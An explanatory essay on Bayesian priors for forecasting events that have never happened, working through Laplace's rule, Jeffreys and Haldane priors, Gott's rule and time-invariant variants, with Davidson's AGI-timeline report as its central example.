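# Uninformative and Domain-Informed Priors in Long-Range Technology Forecasting

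## Forecasting an event that has never happened

Long-range technology forecasting means estimating, often decades ahead, when someone will first build a technology that does not yet exist. The same methods apply to other unprecedented events, such as human extinction. Most of these methods come from Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and has a rule for updating it when evidence arrives.

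Many forecasts start from a long record. The number of transistors on dense computer chips has risen at a fairly steady rate for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, and US GDP per head has risen steadily for about 150 years. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), cites both as cases where a forecaster can measure a quantity's past growth and current rate of change, then extend the trend. Forecasters often have no such trend for predicting when a technology will first be invented, only a record of years in which it was not.

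Dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts gives a probability of zero for anything that has never happened. As Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), points out, this leaves no room for the technology ever to arrive. The same problem arises in medicine and aviation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) mentions a surgeon with a still-perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. Both still carry some risk, and a forecaster has to use something besides the record to estimate it.

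### Ten dry days

Davidson illustrates the point with a traveller who lands in a country she knows little about, sees no rain for ten days, and must estimate the chance of rain the next day.

Each day is a *trial*, a unit of time or effort in which the event could occur. Assume that every day has the same chance of rain, p, which the traveller does not know. (Real weather comes in spells, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short.) Her view on arrival of which values of p are plausible is her *prior*. Ten dry days make the high values of p less plausible, because the chance of such a run is about one in a thousand if p is one half and about 82% if p is one in fifty. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior weight on each value of p by the probability of ten dry days given that value, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new weights are her *posterior*.

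If she has no idea about the climate and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her estimated chance of rain is 1/2 on day one and 1/12 after ten dry days. If she instead expected a dry country and began at 1/50, the same ten days lower her estimate to 1/60. Her estimate falls by a factor of six in the first case but by only a sixth in the second, because she already expected dry weather.

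Perhaps she based the 1/50 on rainfall in the neighbouring countries. Those countries would then be her *reference class*, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. She could also have chosen places at the same latitude, or the same country in other seasons, and each choice might have given a different number. She can't tell from the ten dry days which choice is right.

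### Counting things that did not happen

The sums above use the beta distribution, a family of curves that spread belief over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, fix the curve. The easiest way to read them is as successes and failures that the forecaster imagines having seen before the real trials begin. Real results simply add to the pile. After s real successes and f real failures, the belief is again a beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is its average:

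chance of success on the next trial = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The traveller who knew nothing started with one imagined wet day and one imagined dry day, so after ten dry days the estimated chance of rain was 1/(2 + 10). The traveller who expected a dry country started with one imagined wet day and 49 imagined dry days, so the estimate was 1/(50 + 10). Davidson calls these imagined results "virtual" observations.

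The number of imagined trials matters as well as the proportion of successes. Five imagined successes and five imagined failures give a starting probability of 1/2, and so do twenty of each. After ten real failures, the first probability falls to 1/4 and the second only to 2/5.

The choice of a and b matters little once there are many real successes. The textbook chapter *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model* gives the example of an election where earlier polls justify a prior of a = 45 and b = 55 for a candidate's support. A new poll of 50 voters finds 30 in favour, and the average rises from 45% to 50%. More polls would move it further towards the voters' true level of support. The travellers' estimates would converge in the same way. If rain had fallen on 300 of the first 1,000 days, one would put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30% and the other at 29%.

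When an event has never happened, the forecast depends heavily on the prior. With no observed successes, s is zero and the top of the fraction is just a, the number of imagined successes in the prior, however long the failures go on. A forecaster who halves both a and b keeps the same starting probability, but after a very long run of failures, her estimated chance of success will be about half what it would otherwise have been.

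Winkler and colleagues give a medical example in which the choice of prior could change a decision. An established contrast agent (a substance that makes scans easier to read) causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. A flat prior, which adds one imagined reaction and one imagined non-reaction, puts the risk for the next patient at 1/169, or about 0.6%, four times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what doctors already know, with an average equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution that fits those judgements has 0.042 imagined reactions in about 28 imagined patients (the counts need not be whole numbers). After the same 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022%, about a seventh of the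 old agent's risk.

The same data therefore make the new agent look either worse or much better than the old one, depending on the prior. The informed prior is more sensible, because the other treats it as likely as not that a new contrast agent harms more than half of its patients, which hardly anyone would believe. But the trial is only weak evidence for the sevenfold fall in risk that the informed prior produces, since 167 patients in a row would have no reaction about 78% of the time even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. The fall comes from the tiny value of a, which puts most of the initial belief on risks very close to zero. Choosing a prior therefore takes more than getting its average right. A prior with the same 0.15% average, but based on one whole reaction among 667 patients, gives an estimate of 0.12% after the trial, only slightly below where it started.

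### Two ways to ask about a date

A forecast of when an invention will arrive can give either of two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. The *unconditional* probability for year n is the chance, as seen from the start, that the event will first happen in that year. The *conditional* probability, which statisticians call the *hazard rate*, is the chance that it happens in year n given that it has not happened before.

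In the Princeton course notes *Discrete Time Models*, Rodríguez uses the number of menstrual cycles a couple needs to conceive as an example. The unconditional chance of conceiving in the sixth cycle, judged before the first, accounts for the possibility that the couple conceives earlier. The hazard in the sixth cycle is the chance of conceiving then for couples who have failed five times. It equals the unconditional chance divided by the chance of reaching the sixth cycle without conceiving.

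For the two travellers the figures come out like this:

| | Starts at 1/2 | Starts at 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined wet days and dry days | 1 and 1 | 1 and 49 |
| Chance of ten dry days in a row, seen from day 1 | 1/11 (9%) | 49/59 (83%) |
| Chance that the first rain falls on day 11, seen from day 1 | 1/132 (0.8%) | 49/3,540 (1.4%) |
| Chance of rain on day 11, after ten dry days | 1/12 (8.3%) | 1/60 (1.7%) |

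The last two rows put the travellers in opposite order, so mixing up the rows would reverse the comparison. On arrival, the traveller who expects rain gives day 11 a lower chance of bringing the first rain than the other traveller does, because she thinks it will almost certainly have rained by then. After ten dry days, she gives day 11 the higher chance.

A hazard can fall even when nothing in the world is changing. In the rain example p is fixed, but the traveller is learning about it, so each dry day lowers her estimate of the chance of rain on the next. A person rolling a fair die until a six comes up has a hazard of 1/6 on every roll, because there is nothing left to learn about the die. Epoch AI likewise distinguishes p from a forecaster's probability that an invention will arrive next year, which reflects a belief about p.

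To find the chance that an event happens by a certain date, the forecaster calculates the chance that it happens in none of the periods up to then and subtracts that from one. After ten dry days, the first traveller's chances of a dry day on each of the next five days are 11/12, 12/13, 13/14, 14/15 and 15/16. Their product is 11/16, so the chance of rain within five days is 5/16, or about 31%. The second traveller's chance is 5/64, or about 8%. Using 11/12 for all five days would be a small mistake here (35% instead of 31%), because it ignores what the first traveller would learn from each further dry day.

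### How much to let in

Forecasters disagree about how much knowledge of the subject belongs in the prior. Some rules use none. The best known, Laplace's rule of succession, gives rain tomorrow and a cure for ageing next year the same probability if their records of past successes and failures are the same. Statisticians call the prior behind such a rule *uninformative*. It is derived from a formal principle, such as symmetry, and is meant to assume as little as possible. A *domain-informed* prior uses knowledge about the kind of event being forecast.

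At the other extreme, a forecaster can model the technology itself. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra did so in a draft report on "transformative" AI. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and when that much would become affordable. Epoch AI describes Cotra's approach as an inside view and Davidson's as an outside view, terms associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A forecaster taking the outside view looks at how similar undertakings have gone and ignores the particular plan for the current one.

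A detailed model can use the most evidence, but its dates depend on claims about what drives progress. Cotra's model, for example, assumes roughly that computation is the main bottleneck. A rule that uses no facts about the subject avoids such claims, but it also leaves out common knowledge, such as that hard projects seldom succeed in their first year. Davidson's "semi-informative" prior falls between the two. It uses general facts about similar projects but leaves out detailed evidence about the technology's own progress.

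### Davidson's question

Davidson's report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A collection of narrower systems would qualify if together they covered the same range of tasks.

The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, and building something like AGI has been one of its central aims from the start. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation that year. Each year this person learns only the inputs to AI research, such as the researcher-years and computation used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They hear nothing about chess programs, chatbots or anything else the field has produced. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by some later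 year.

The isolated person's answer is a reasonable degree of belief, which Davidson distinguishes from "objective chances". Strictly, it is a posterior, because it already accounts for the failures up to the end of 2020. Davidson still calls it a prior because the reader is supposed to update it again on everything the bulletin left out, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, and what AI researchers expect. The more confidence a reader has in that evidence, the less weight the isolated person's answer should get.

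Davidson's isolated person has some benefit of hindsight. The person knows that science and engineering have a long run of successes behind them, that AGI would probably have a massive effect on society, and that most relevant experts regard it as feasible in principle, for which the report cites a 2017 survey. The report also treats AI as a serious scientific field from 1956 on, though Davidson concedes that a sceptic at the time might have seen a young offshoot of computer science that could turn out to be a fad. This hindsight probably raises the estimate, since a person who knew only what people knew in 1956 would have had to give more weight to the chance that the field would fail. It is less of a problem for a reader who wants a starting point today, because AI is now clearly a serious field.

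If each year is a trial, the isolated person can easily count the failures, which Davidson puts at 64 at the start of 2020. The bulletin does not include a and b, the numbers of imagined successes and failures to add before the observed ones.

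## Rules that assume no knowledge of the subject

The oldest way to choose a and b is to set both to one, as the traveller who knew nothing about the climate did. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace arrived at this choice by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes the model Laplace published in 1814. An urn holds an unknown mix of black and white balls, and someone draws a ball and puts it back, n times. If every possible fraction of black balls was equally likely at the start and all n draws were white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*.

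### Deriving the rule

The rule can be derived without calculus. Pick n + 1 numbers at random between 0 and 1. Let the first be p, the unknown chance of success, and count each later number as a success if it falls below p. Each of those n trials then succeeds with probability p. They all fail exactly when the first number is the smallest of the n + 1. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).

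By the same argument, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). For someone who has already seen n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is the ratio of these two numbers, (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

chance of a success within the next m trials = m / (n + 1 + m)

After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m trials succeeds, which is 1/(n + 2) when m = 1. Davidson applies the rule to AGI, treating each year as a trial. With 64 failures up to the start of 2020 and 16 more trials before 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. (Davidson's printed product has a seventeenth factor, which would make it 17/82, or about 21%.) The chance for 2020 alone is 1/66. The chance reaches 50% when m = n + 1, which is 65 years after the start of 2020,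 at the end of 2084.

Laplace didn't think anyone should rely on the rule of succession alone. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and used the rule to put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

### Is a flat prior the neutral one?

The usual defence of the flat prior is the *principle of indifference*, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. This works well for a die, which has six obvious possibilities, but a success rate has no such list. A forecaster could describe the chance of rain either as a probability, p, or as odds, p/(1 − p), and a prior that is flat on p is not flat on the odds. It gives a probability of 1/2 to odds between 0 and 1 but only 1/6 to odds between 1 and 2.

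The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives the same forecast however the forecaster describes the unknown. His rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish one value of the unknown from nearby values. When p, the probability of success, is close to 0 or 1, yes-or-no trials distinguish nearby values best, so the Jeffreys prior puts extra weight near both ends. Davidson interprets this as reflecting the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Using this prior is equivalent to imagining half a success and half a failure before seeing any data.

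The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried another way to remove the arbitrariness in *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968). One of his tools is the principle of *maximum entropy*, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what the forecaster knows. This is not enough for a continuous quantity, because how spread out a distribution looks depends on the scale of measurement. Jaynes therefore added an argument from *transformation groups*, which are sets of changes, such as a change of units, that leave the problem essentially the same. Two people who are equally ignorant of how often something happens should hold the same prior even if one measures time in seconds and the other in years. Only a density proportional to 1/rate meets this requirement. It is flat in the logarithm of the rate, so the range from one event a year to ten gets as much weight as the range from ten to a hundred.

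For yes-or-no trials, Jaynes's argument gives a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which statisticians call the *Haldane prior*. BIPM (1980), a report from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, works through the argument and accepts that it settles both priors, neither of which is close to flat.

The Haldane prior corresponds to no imagined successes and no imagined failures, so the estimate is the plain ratio of successes to attempts. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended this ratio as a general method. The prior is not strictly a probability distribution, since its total is infinite.

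The table applies each prior to AGI, with 64 failed years by the start of 2020.

| Prior | Imagined successes and failures | Chance of AGI in 2020 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 1/66 (1.5%) | 20% |
| Jeffreys | ½ and ½ | 1/130 (0.8%) | 10.5% |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the project has succeeded doesn't reach 50% until about 2212, more than a century later than under Laplace's. Both priors give a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is a strange assumption for a hard project. They differ only in that failures lower the estimate faster under Jeffreys.

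Jeffreys's rule also depends on how the observer plans to collect the data. The prior in the table is for someone who decides in advance to watch for a fixed number of years. For someone who plans to watch until the first success, which seems closer to what a forecaster of inventions does, the rule gives a density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). After any unbroken run of failures, that prior puts the chance of success at zero, as Haldane's does. Two people with the same record of failures could therefore both use Jeffreys's rule, and one would get 10.5% and the other zero.

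### Forecasting from age alone

Some rules use a length of time instead of a count of trials. They forecast how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. For an invention, they forecast how long the period before it exists will last.

These rules mostly lead to the *Pareto distribution*, a curve with a long tail. If something has lasted for a time t₀, the chance that its total life exceeds t is (t₀/t)^α, where the exponent α sets how fast the chance falls. With α = 1, the chance of reaching three times the present age is 1/3. At the start of 2020, AGI had been pursued for 64 years without success. With α = 1, the chance that this continues to the start of 2036, or 80 years in total, is 64/80. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 20%, almost the same as Laplace's rule gives.

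The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to keep lasting longer. It is named after Lindy's, a New York deli, and the name comes from a 1964 article about predicting comedians' careers. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot formulated it as a law in 1982, and the essayist Nassim Taleb later popularized it with examples such as books, which Taleb expects to stay in print for as long again as they already have. Ord points out that "as long again" has two incompatible meanings. α is 1 if the *median* remaining life equals the present age, and 2 if the *average* does, since the long tail pulls the average up. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% on the median reading and 36% on the average one.

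Ord also shows that the effect can appear when nothing is getting sturdier. Suppose, in a continuous-time version of Laplace's urn, that something has a constant hazard rate, but the forecaster doesn't know the rate and treats every value from zero to some maximum as equally likely. The estimated hazard then falls with time, as the traveller's estimate of rain did. It becomes roughly proportional to 1/t, and the forecast approaches a Pareto curve with α = 1.

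The result still holds under some changes to the assumptions. If the true hazard rises in proportion to time, perhaps because more people work on the problem each year, the curve is still a Pareto, with α = 2. The result fails if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fails eventually if the forecaster is sure the rate is above some fixed minimum, because the estimated hazard then can't fall below that minimum.

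### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same curve without hazard rates. Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that the idea came on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing made the visit's timing special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after the visit.

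Gott (1993) published the argument in *Nature* with a 95% interval, in which the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For AGI in 2020, that interval runs from about 20 months to about 2,500 years. One forecaster in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, an online collection of predictions from 2020, used the 50% interval and got 21 to 192 years, with a median of 64, assuming AGI arrives at some point.

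The 95% interval has done well in tests. Gott's *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) checked it against the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day the *Nature* paper came out. By July 2003 the interval had held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one undecided. This is weaker support than it seems. Ord shows that if someone guesses each person's remaining life as equal to their age, once in every year of every life, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the lifespans are. This holds even for people, whose remaining years shrink as they age, although the guesses for a newborn or a 90-year-old will be far off.

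The physicist Carlton Caves made the same objection using dogs. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a list of 24 dogs owned by members of one university department. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. In 2000 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live that long, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined because, he said, the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, and the oldest dogs are special by definition. All six had died by 2008, before reaching twice their ages at the time of the offer.

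Caves accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but argues that a forecaster should stop using that fact once they know the age of a particular thing. They should instead take their prior over total lifetimes, drop the lifetimes shorter than its current age, and rescale the rest. This gives Gott's rule only if the prior density was proportional to 1/T², where T is the total lifetime.

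Gott instead starts from a prior density proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, the same log-flat form that Jaynes derived for rates. The longer something lasts, the less likely one is to see it at any particular age, since there are more ages at which one could have seen it. This adds another factor of 1/T and produces the rule. Caves objects that long-lived things are also more likely to exist when someone looks, which cancels the extra factor. Gott replies that this correction applies when there are real data on lifetimes, and that a forecaster who doesn't know even the scale of T should use the 1/T prior.

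The two methods therefore represent ignorance differently. If a forecaster starts from a prior proportional to 1/T and updates in Caves's way, the remaining distribution has an infinite total and gives no forecast. Caves advises using Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, which excludes most human projects. Gott's rule is also hard to apply to AGI because far more people were asking when AGI would arrive in 2020 than in 1960, so a randomly chosen person who asks is unlikely to be asking at a random time in the wait.

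Gott agrees that data on similar cases, where they exist, can give better forecasts than his rule. He uses the example of Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. Gott's rule gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed it to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitution's term limits and election dates narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

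Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) applied this kind of reasoning to AI several years before Davidson. *Predicting AGI* argues for a Pareto distribution, partly from Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate and partly from dimensional analysis, which asks what forecast is possible when the elapsed time is the only quantity available. The paper forecasts when researchers will be able to see clearly how much work remains, rather than when AGI will arrive. *New Paper*, the announcement by MIRI, the research institute that released the work, compares this point to an aeroplane starting to taxi to the runway. Fallenstein and Mennen give a 20% chance that it comes between 40 and 90 years from the time of writing. A Pareto curve with α = 1 gives that figure after 60 years without success, and gives a one-in-three chance for the first 30 years. They conclude that strategies that produce results soon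 deserve more weight than they would under a less lopsided distribution with the same median.

### Flat in the rate or flat in the waiting time

A forecaster who knows nothing about an event could treat either all yearly rates or all waiting times as equally likely. These two choices give nearly opposite priors. If every waiting time up to 10,000 years is equally likely, the event probably takes thousands of years, and its yearly rate is almost certainly tiny. If every rate up to one a year is equally likely, the event almost certainly happens at least once a century.

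*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner model the start of life as a random event with a constant but unknown rate, and they allow for a selection effect. Evolution on Earth took almost four billion years to get from simple life to creatures that could ask how easily life starts. If it always takes that long, anyone who asks must live on a planet where life started early, however rare such planets are.

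Life's early start on Earth is only modest evidence that life arises at a high rate. Its strength is roughly the time life had to start, while still leaving time for observers to evolve, divided by the time it took. In the case Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, life had 3 billion years and took 0.2 billion, so the early start is 15 times as likely if the rate is very high as if it is very low. In their most conservative case, the ratio is only 1.1.

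They then try priors that are flat in the rate, in its logarithm and in the waiting time. The rates range from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, except that the rate-flat prior starts from zero. The table shows the chance, in the optimistic case, that the rate is below one per billion years.

| Prior flat in | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
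| The logarithm of the rate | 50% | about 12% |
| The waiting time | 99.9% | over 99% |

With the top and bottom priors, the evidence hardly affects the result. Spiegel and Turner make the same criticism of an earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who concluded that life is probably common on Earth-like planets. Lineweaver and Davis gave equal weight to every probability that life starts within a billion years, which for low rates is the same as a prior flat in the rate.

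Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-flat prior. Its one real advantage is that it is the same whether the forecaster thinks in rates or waiting times. But it needs a lowest allowed rate, since otherwise it spreads belief over infinitely many orders of magnitude. Spiegel and Turner try minimums as low as one origin of life in the whole observable universe, and find that their 95% lower bound on the rate falls without limit as the minimum does. They would learn much more from finding a second, independent origin of life than from any choice of prior, because observers don't need a second origin to exist.

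The astronomer David Kipping tries to avoid the problem in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) and *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) by comparing a "fast" origin of life with a "slow" one instead of estimating the rate. He assumes the speed for the evolution of intelligence that is least favourable to the fast hypothesis. In the case that applies here, the evidence favours fast over slow by a factor of at least T/2t, where T is the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere and t is the time life took to appear. If T is 5.3 billion years and t is 0.7 billion, based on the oldest fossils, T/2t is 3.8. A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which cuts t to about 0.2 billion years and raises T/2t to 13, above the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence.

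Kipping notes that the new date may not hold up. Even if it does, the ratio only multiplies the odds the reader started with, so someone who thought a slow origin 100 times as likely as a fast one would still think it about 8 times as likely. Kipping's method takes the prior over rates out of the calculation, but readers still have to supply a prior over the two hypotheses.

An AGI forecaster who knows only that nobody has succeeded has less information than if there had been a first success. If the rate is between one success per 10,000 years and one per year, and 64 years have passed without any, a prior flat in the rate gives a 20% chance of AGI within the next 16 years. A log-flat prior gives 5%, and a prior flat in the waiting time gives 0.7%.

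The log-flat figure also depends on the lowest rate allowed. It is 9% if the minimum is one success in 1,000 years and 2.5% if it is one in a million years. The forecaster can't work out the right minimum from the record of failures, so choosing one means judging how hard AGI might be.

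## Why these rules give unrealistic forecasts

A forecaster who used Laplace's rule when AI research began in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within a year at 50%. Before any trials, the rule gives a chance of m/(m + 1) of at least one success in the first m trials, so the forecast would have been 10/11, or 91%, for the first ten years and 64/65, or 98%, for the 64 years up to 2020. The Jeffreys prior gives 82% for the first ten years and 93% by 2020.

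Davidson considers these figures far too high because very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The forecaster Nuño Sempere questioned this in the comments on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), pointing out that the founders of the field were very hopeful. In their proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, they wrote that ten people could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Davidson accepted this as a reason for a somewhat higher starting probability, though nowhere near 50%. Even in a list of some of the fastest and most dramatic advances in technology, the average milestone took more than 50 years, and the list left out projects that failed. The proposal is also weaker evidence than it seems,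 because an advance on one problem falls far short of a program that can do virtually any cognitive task.

### The length of a trial

The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts, which the forecaster has to choose. Suppose each trial lasts u years, T years have passed without success, and the question is about the next t years. There have then been T/u failures, and t/u trials are still to come. Putting these numbers into Laplace's rule gives:

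chance of success within the next t years = t / (T + t + u)

At the start of research, T is zero. Yearly trials give a 10/11 (91%) chance of AGI in the first ten years, as before. Two-year trials give 10/12 (83%), monthly trials give more than 99%, and a single ten-year trial gives 50%. The facts about AGI are the same in every case, but the forecasts differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length. With monthly trials, this means a 50% chance of AGI in the first month and a 92% chance in the first year.

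The problem fades as failures accumulate, because u becomes small relative to T. For the period from the start of 2020 to the start of 2036, the formula gives 20.0% with monthly trials, 19.8% with yearly trials and 19.5% with two-year trials. Sempere made this point by assuming that AGI could not arrive before 2028 and calculating the chance that it would arrive by 2036. The result was about 10% whether the trials were days or years.

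Davidson agreed, but replied that the unit stops mattering only once the rule has made it very likely that AGI would already exist. With a unit of u years, the rule initially gives AGI a T/(T + u) chance of arriving within the first T years, which is close to 1 when u is small compared with T. Since AGI does not exist, forecasts based on different units agree only after all of them have performed poorly.

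### A version that does not depend on the unit

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows the same problem with earthquakes. An imaginary region has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial with no earthquake and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials with no earthquake and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

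Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to stop dividing time into trials. They assume that the event can happen at any moment, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year, so the chance of a quiet period of t years is e^(−λt). For the prior on λ they use Jaynes's density, 1/λ, which is the same in any unit of time. If S events happen in T years, the likelihood of that record is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). Multiplying it by the prior gives each rate a weight of

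λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT)

These weights add up, over all rates, to a total proportional to 1/T^S. To find the chance that the next t years are quiet, the forecaster multiplies each weight by e^(−λt) and adds them up again. This only changes T to T + t, so the new total is proportional to 1/(T + t)^S. Dividing it by the old total gives the answer:

chance of no event in the next t years = (T / (T + t))^S

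If nothing has happened yet, S is zero and the formula, like the Haldane prior, gives a 100% chance that nothing ever will. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imagined event, which raises the exponent to S + 1. They leave it at S if the forecaster started the observation period at the first recorded event, because a record chosen to begin with an event was bound to contain one. For an event that has never happened, the chance of another t years without it is then T/(T + t). Gott's rule gives the same result, and so does Laplace's as u shrinks to zero.

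The choice between this rule and Laplace's matters less when there are many events to count. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil use the last three on record as of 2022 and get a 62% chance of another before 2030. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With the last 14, which go back to 1906, their rule gives 56% and Laplace's with yearly trials gives about 60%.

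Removing the unit makes the forecast worse for a project that has just begun. After one month of AI research, the time-invariant rule would have given a 92% chance of AGI within the following year, and an even earlier forecast would have been closer to 100%. Sevilla and Erdil accept that the rule works badly when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend it as a quick estimate, but think a prior based on similar cases is better when the forecaster has enough information to build one.

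### How long the early error lasts

Sixty-four years without AGI lower Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/66 a year. A second forecaster, who in 1956 gave the first year only a 1/300 chance of success and held that view with the strength of one imagined success in 300 imagined trials, would estimate 1/364 after the same 64 failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20% for the first forecaster and 4% for the second.

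| Failed years so far | Laplace's rule | Prior that began at 1/300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/300 | 150 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/310 | 26 |
| 64 | 1/66 | 1/364 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 1/302 | 1/600 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 1/3,002 | 1/3,300 | 1.1 |

Each failure adds one to both denominators, so they always differ by 298, though this difference matters less as they grow. Laplace's estimate would not fall to 1/300, where the second forecaster started, until the start of 2254.

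Davidson says the error arises because, under an uninformative prior, the record of failures is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But there was reason for doubt even before the first failure, because ambitious projects usually take a long time. A forecaster who accounts for this starts with a lower probability, which the same record then reduces further.

The flat prior makes it very unlikely that a project is hard. It gives only a 1% chance that the yearly probability of success is below 1/100, and a 0.1% chance that it is below 1/1,000. After 64 failures these chances rise to 48% and 6%, so the forecaster still thinks it more likely than not that AGI has at least a 1% chance of arriving in any given year. The essay *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* objects that a flat prior gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 the same weight as the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457.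 Many processes rarely succeed, so their probabilities fall in the first range, but it is hard to think of a reason for a probability to fall in the second.

### Knowledge the forecaster already had

Laplace's rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper that dates from 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. It would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year that two countries had nuclear weapons. Davidson's summary of the report for Open Philanthropy describes someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for about another month because it has stood for a month so far. The guess is unreasonable because most buildings last for decades. Davidson concludes that Laplace's rule works only when a thing's past duration is the main reason to expect it to continue.

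Issa Rice is not fully convinced by the example. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* agrees that a forecaster should use what they know about other buildings, but argues that someone who had never seen a building could reasonably guess another month. The guess would be wrong, but with so little data any other method would be wrong too. This is a fair defence of the rule for someone that ignorant, but it does not help someone forecasting AGI, who knows about many other research projects.

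The contrast agent studied by Winkler, Smith and Fryback shows how badly ignoring prior knowledge can distort medical forecasts. A flat prior puts the chance that the first patient has a serious reaction at 50%, and the chance of at least one reaction among 167 patients at more than 99%. Laplace's rule would rate the new agent as safe as the old one only after 665 patients in a row had no serious reaction. Until then, a regulator who relied on the rule would judge any new agent more dangerous than the old one, even if it came from a family of drugs with an excellent record.

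### Counting the failures twice

A forecaster who lowers the starting probability could also end up with a forecast that is too low. Sempere suspected that people call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody built it in the first 65 years. If so, a low starting probability already accounts for those failures, and updating on them would count them twice.

Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, because AGI would allow the automation of nearly all labour. But Davidson also admitted that knowing AGI had not yet been developed might have made the report's preferred range for the starting probability, 1/1,000 to 1/100, too low. Hindsight is a real danger for anyone who picks the number by intuition, and a smaller one if the number comes from the records of other projects, which do not depend on whether AI research has succeeded. But the forecaster still has to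 decide which projects are similar to AGI, and hindsight can affect that choice too.

### When the simple rule is good enough

The ratio in the last column of the table indicates how far Laplace's estimate is too high. If a forecaster begins with a first-trial probability of 1/N and one imagined success, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is even, so N is roughly the number of trials the forecaster expected the project to need. After n failures, Laplace's estimate is too high by a factor of (n + N)/(n + 2), which is about 2 when n equals N and about 1.1 when n is ten times N.

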